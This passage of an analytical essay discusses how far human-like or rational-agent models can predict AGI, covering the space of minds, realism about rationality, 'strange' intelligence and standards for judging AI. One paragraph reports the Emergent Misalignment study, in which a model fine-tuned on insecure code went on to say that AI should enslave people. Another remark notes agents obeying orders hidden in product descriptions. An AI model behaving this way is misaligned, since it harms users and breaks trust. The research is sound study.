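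In an earlier chapter, "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model", Yampolskiy and Fox argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014) treats that space as the set of computer programs that exhibit intelligence. Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* draws it as a sphere in which human minds and everything they might grow into fill only part of the volume. If nearly all possible minds are unlike ours, an AGI that thought as people do would seem a remarkable coincidence.

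The size of the space proves less than this suggests, because engineers do not pick programs from it at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet nearly every book in a library makes sense. Yampolskiy himself includes accurate simulations of human brains in the space, so a machine could in principle have a fully human mind. The argument refutes the assumption that an AGI must resemble people, but it does not show how likely a resemblance is, which depends on how developers build the system.

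More specific evidence that human abilities are peculiar to humans comes from a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon scrambled them in an infant, in a fixed pattern, all the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the brain is wired to treat neighbouring fibres as carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A program without this built-in assumption would learn equally well from either arrangement, though it would also lack the head start that the assumption gives. A machine may therefore easily learn a task that no person could ever learn.

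Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that humans are not general intelligences, that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that the jump from human level to far beyond it will be sudden. These conclusions follow from his definition, under which a system is AGI only if it can learn anything that any agent can learn. Under the more common definition, which requires only human-level performance, AGI could come well before superintelligence. But a definition cannot establish how fast machines would advance from human level to superintelligence.

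### Reasons to expect human-like machines

The argument from the space of minds is much weaker if developers start from human material, either the brain or human writing.

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an AGI that learns as the human brain does. He divides the brain into a large part, including the cortex, that learns nearly everything within a lifetime, and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives such as hunger. Engineers might reproduce the learning part and write drives of their own. The resulting AGI would learn and plan much as people do, so neuroscience would help to predict it. But it would have no compassion or shame unless the engineers worked out how the brain produces them. The human model would therefore predict the AGI's thinking much better than its goals. However, nobody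 knows whether developers will take this route, and the most capable systems so far are language models, which learn very differently from infants.

Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) concerns existing systems. To predict human writing, a language model has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. On Anthropic's account, later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. An observer can then predict the assistant by asking what sort of person would behave as it did in the training examples.

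The account in which training selects a character fits a 2025 experiment better than its rivals do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The trained model then gave harmful answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a class on computer security. An analyst who saw the model only as an agent with a new goal, to write flawed code, would have no reason to expect either result. Both make sense if training selects a character, because someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's software is probably malicious and a teacher's assistant is not.

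Anthropic published its account after this experiment, however, so the result is weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction would be. The office shopkeeper that promised to arrive in a blue blazer was acting as a human shopkeeper in a story might, but human writing also contains saints, swindlers and robots that turn on their makers. Nearly any behaviour can therefore be matched to some character after the fact, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. The account yields a prediction only if the observer names the character in advance. It also does not easily explain why some agents obey orders hidden in a seller's product description, which few characters would do. And if developers rely more on rewards for results and less on text, there will be less reason to expect the original character to survive.

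If the human model failed, AI would be harder to predict. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* argues that people understand each other's thoughts by relying on a large, unstated shared background. If an AI's abilities came from a different background, a thought that looked familiar could have unfamiliar effects, which people would struggle to predict. This difficulty is a reason to want human-like machines, but it is not evidence that developers will build them. It is also a problem for using the rational-agent model as a fallback, because that model requires knowing a machine's goals, and an observer who can't interpret the machine's thinking may be unable to discover them.

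### Whether any simple theory fits

The rational-agent model assumes that a short theory can describe any sufficiently capable mind. In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named this attitude "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, people still disagree about what the dispute over it is.

Ngo thought that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than like momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity, whether for a planet or a tennis ball. Fitness is just as useful an idea in biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for a particular animal's fitness, because it depends on almost everything about the animal and its surroundings. Human and animal minds are messy, as are neural networks, yet human minds cope with new situations.

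The choice of model matters most when someone extrapolates from familiar minds to much more capable ones. Treating a friend as an agent with beliefs and goals is good enough to predict that she will take an umbrella. The same description may also work for a mind far beyond any human one, except in extreme conditions, as Newton's physics does. Or it may rest on experience too limited to apply, like a cave dweller's reasoning about outer space from throwing stones. In that case, "the same agent, only much smarter" has no definite meaning, because a mind with conflicting drives could develop in many different ways.

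One participant supported Ngo's doubts with an example from computing. The ordinary method of multiplying two 2 × 2 grids of numbers takes eight multiplications and is easy to state. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven but is harder to follow, and the methods with the best theoretical speeds for huge grids are far more complicated. If better algorithms tend to be messier, a mind well above the human level might fit a simple theory worse than a human mind does. Another participant replied that a full account of how birds fly would be enormously long, but engineers needed little of it to build aircraft that fly faster and carry more than birds.

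Abram Demski, who helped to develop the theory of bounded inductive rationality, agreed with Ngo that rationality is more like fitness than momentum, but denied that this made it a poor subject for theory. Nobody can write down the fitness function of a giraffe, yet the theory of evolution explains features that very different animals share, and Demski wanted a theory that would do the same for agents. He also rejected the suggestion that such research is only about perfect minds, since logical induction concerns reasoners with limited computation.

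Ngo accepted part of this reply but still doubted that perfect rationality made sense as a limiting case. By analogy, a biologist can say that one animal is fitter than another, but a perfectly fit animal, with an unlimited lifespan and unlimited offspring, may not be a coherent idea. He has since come to hold something close to the view he criticised, but he expects real agents, including some far above human level, to look more like coalitions of smaller agents than like AIXI.

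Demski's comparison is fair, but it also suggests how little such a theory might predict. Evolutionary theory explains why so many species produce about as many sons as daughters, but nobody could have derived the platypus from it. A theory of agents might likewise predict some things that most AGIs will do, such as trading a less valuable resource for a more valuable one, but almost nothing that distinguishes one AGI from another.

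### Abilities that fit no single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to keep combining abilities far above human level with mistakes that few people would make. They call this "strange" intelligence, as opposed to "familiar" human intelligence. A machine can be familiar because it behaves like a person or because it works like one internally.

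Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can rank such different minds on one scale without making arbitrary choices. Suppose one system scores 90 for reading and 20 for interpreting scenes, while another scores 50 for both. With equal weights, the first system leads by 55 to 50. If interpreting scenes counts double, the second leads by 50 to 43. Nothing about the systems determines which weights are right. A forecast that machines will reach human level in a certain year therefore describes no definite event until the forecaster chooses the tasks and weights. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they extend, warns that people who expect to see a machine that acts just like them before superintelligence arrives may be caught off guard.

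Chilson and Schwitzgebel take their example of a strange error from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture in ways no person notices and cause a program that labelled the original correctly to get the new one badly wrong. Some critics took this as proof that the programs had learned no real concepts, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to patterns that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither one absurd failure nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to show how broadly capable a system is.

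This advice is sound for anyone designing tests, but it is of little use to a forecaster, who learns to expect surprises but not which ones. Abilities rise together in people, and if they also do across AI models, a single score will lose less information, because most reasonable weightings will give similar rankings. The comparison with illusions also understates a practical difference, since an attacker can search for a program's blind spot automatically and then use it against every copy, much as researchers trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo.

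### The source of AI's standard

A machine that is hard to predict still needs judging once it acts. In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, Besold and Uckelman argue that the standard AI researchers apply is at bottom a description of how people reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want machines that they can understand and work with, and they fear agents whose behaviour seems chaotic.
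2. Human reasoning is the only commonly accepted example of rationality, so designers use it as their benchmark.
3. People often fall short of logic and probability theory, as the selection task and the Linda problem show.
4. A machine that never fell short would not reason as people do. It would unsettle them, and would almost certainly fail Turing's test.
5. The standard for AI is therefore how people do reason, and not how they ought to.

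A description of human behaviour can serve as a standard without contradiction, because in some jobs a flawless performer would be worse than one that reproduces human flaws. Engineers judge a speech synthesiser by how people actually pronounce words, including how they slur them. An artificial enemy pilot in a training exercise ought to make a human pilot's mistakes, because trainees will have to fight human pilots.

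The problem with Besold and Uckelman's argument is the step from saying that a machine should be understandable to saying that it should be human-like. They rely on the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that robots become eerie when they look almost but not quite human, though they acknowledge that the evidence for it is inconsistent. Even if the effect is real, a machine could avoid it by being plainly unlike a person. A machine also does not have to reason like a person to be predictable. For example, a doctor can follow a program that adds up points for five risk factors and recommends a scan above a certain total, even if no doctor would make a diagnosis that way.

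Many AI systems are also possible counterexamples to the argument, because their builders ignored human reasoning. Besold and Uckelman treat machine translation, pocket calculators and AIXI as exceptions. The table lists these alongside systems from Go, mathematics and military training.

| System | What counts as success | Part played by human reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Correct arithmetic | None |
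| AlphaGo Zero | Winning under the rules of Go | None |
| AlphaProof | A proof that passes an automatic check | None in the check |
| AIXI | The highest expected reward | None |
| Machine translation | A text that readers of both languages accept | Settles what is a good translation, but not how to produce it |
| Artificial enemy pilot | Useful practice for trainees | The machine should share human errors |

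Reasoning unlike a person would count against only the pilot. Besold and Uckelman's conclusion therefore holds for machines meant to resemble people, and to a lesser extent for machines that work closely with people, but it is too strong for AI in general. They nearly concede this when they remark that nobody urgently needs more agents with merely human abilities, since people can produce those naturally.

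Dietrich, Fields and colleagues add in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that "human intelligence" is ill-defined and that people often confuse it with other parts of human psychology. A designer copying human reasoning would have to decide, for example, whether it includes the habit of favouring one's own side in an argument.

### What utility leaves out

Besold and Uckelman argue that rationality takes more than maximising utility, and they want machines that can listen to good arguments as well as make them. They use the economist Tyler Cowen's distinction between three kinds of rationality. Instrumental rationality means choosing good means to one's ends. Procedural rationality concerns whether the way an agent forms its values makes sense, and expressive rationality concerns whether it has the right ends or values. A typing error might lead an office system to maximise the number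 of emails it sends instead of the number of queries it resolves. If the system pursued that goal flawlessly, it would be rational by the standard of expected utility theory, but a human clerk who did the same without questioning the instruction would seem to lack sense.

They also point out that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook ranks learning agents above agents that merely maximise utility. This is weak support, because AIXI learns about its environment as part of maximising reward. But AIXI does not evaluate whether the reward is worth having, so the objection about ends still stands. As a partial remedy, Russell has proposed making a machine uncertain about what people want, so that it treats their objections as evidence. Such a machine would take the clerk's kind of doubt into account because doing so raised its expected utility, but its final aim of satisfying people's preferences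 would still be fixed.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa calls a way of behaving rational for someone if she would not wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By this standard, Savage's first answer to the Allais problem was irrational, because he changed it after studying the gambles, but the same answer is rational for people who stand by it. The test is easy to give to a language model, but an assistant trained to be agreeable may change its answer after any criticism, so the experimenter would also have to present a faulty analysis and check that the model rejected it. Gilboa's standard is also lenient towards agents too limited to understand the analysis, since they can never count as irrational.

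### Three verdicts on one route

Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. The machine fails to multiply 317 by 913, and its makers explain that most people would fail too. This is a good excuse by a human standard, but by the ideal standard the machine should have answered 289,421. By the bounded standard, the machine should do the best its own hardware allows, so the excuse also fails if it runs on an ordinary computer, which could calculate the product almost instantly. In that case the bounded and ideal standards agree, because the hardware can produce the right answer.

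All three verdicts can differ when a machine cannot find the best answer. Suppose a machine has one second to plan a delivery route to 300 addresses.

| Planner | Average route |
|---|---|
| An experienced human dispatcher | 112 km |
| The machine | 108 km |
| The best program that the machine's computer could run in one second | 103 km |
| An ideal planner with unlimited computation | 100 km |

The machine does well by the human standard, since it saves 4 km a day. Its routes are 5 km too long by the bounded standard, so somebody should rewrite the program. They are 8 km too long by the ideal standard, but no programmer could remove the last 3 km without a faster computer or more time. The ideal figure still helps the owner, because it shows that a faster computer could save at most 3 km more than a better program would.

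Now suppose the owner buys a faster computer but keeps the old program, which makes no use of the extra speed. The best program could now average 101 km. The machine plans the same routes as before, yet its shortfall by the bounded standard grows from 5 km to 7 km. The larger shortfall is a fair criticism of the design, but it doesn't matter to a customer waiting for a parcel. The bounded standard is also the hardest to apply, because nobody knows what the best possible program would achieve. In practice an engineer would compare the machine with the best program anyone had found, and the verdict would change whenever someone found a better one.

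A human standard is easier to apply, but how demanding it is depends on what people are good at. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, notes that people are far worse at finding the longest route between points than the shortest, and do even worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. A program that planned long routes for a sightseeing bus could therefore match people and still perform very poorly.

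The human standard is right for deciding whether to replace the dispatcher, as long as the firm counts the machine's strange errors. Suppose the figure of 108 km covers only normal days, and that on one day in 50 the machine, still with its original computer, sends the van on a 300 km detour that no dispatcher would consider. This adds an average of 6 km a day, so the machine's true average is 114 km and the firm should keep the dispatcher. A check that rejected any route over 150 km and ran the planner again would take very little computation. The missing check is therefore a worse fault by the bounded standard than the 5 km that the machine wastes on normal days.
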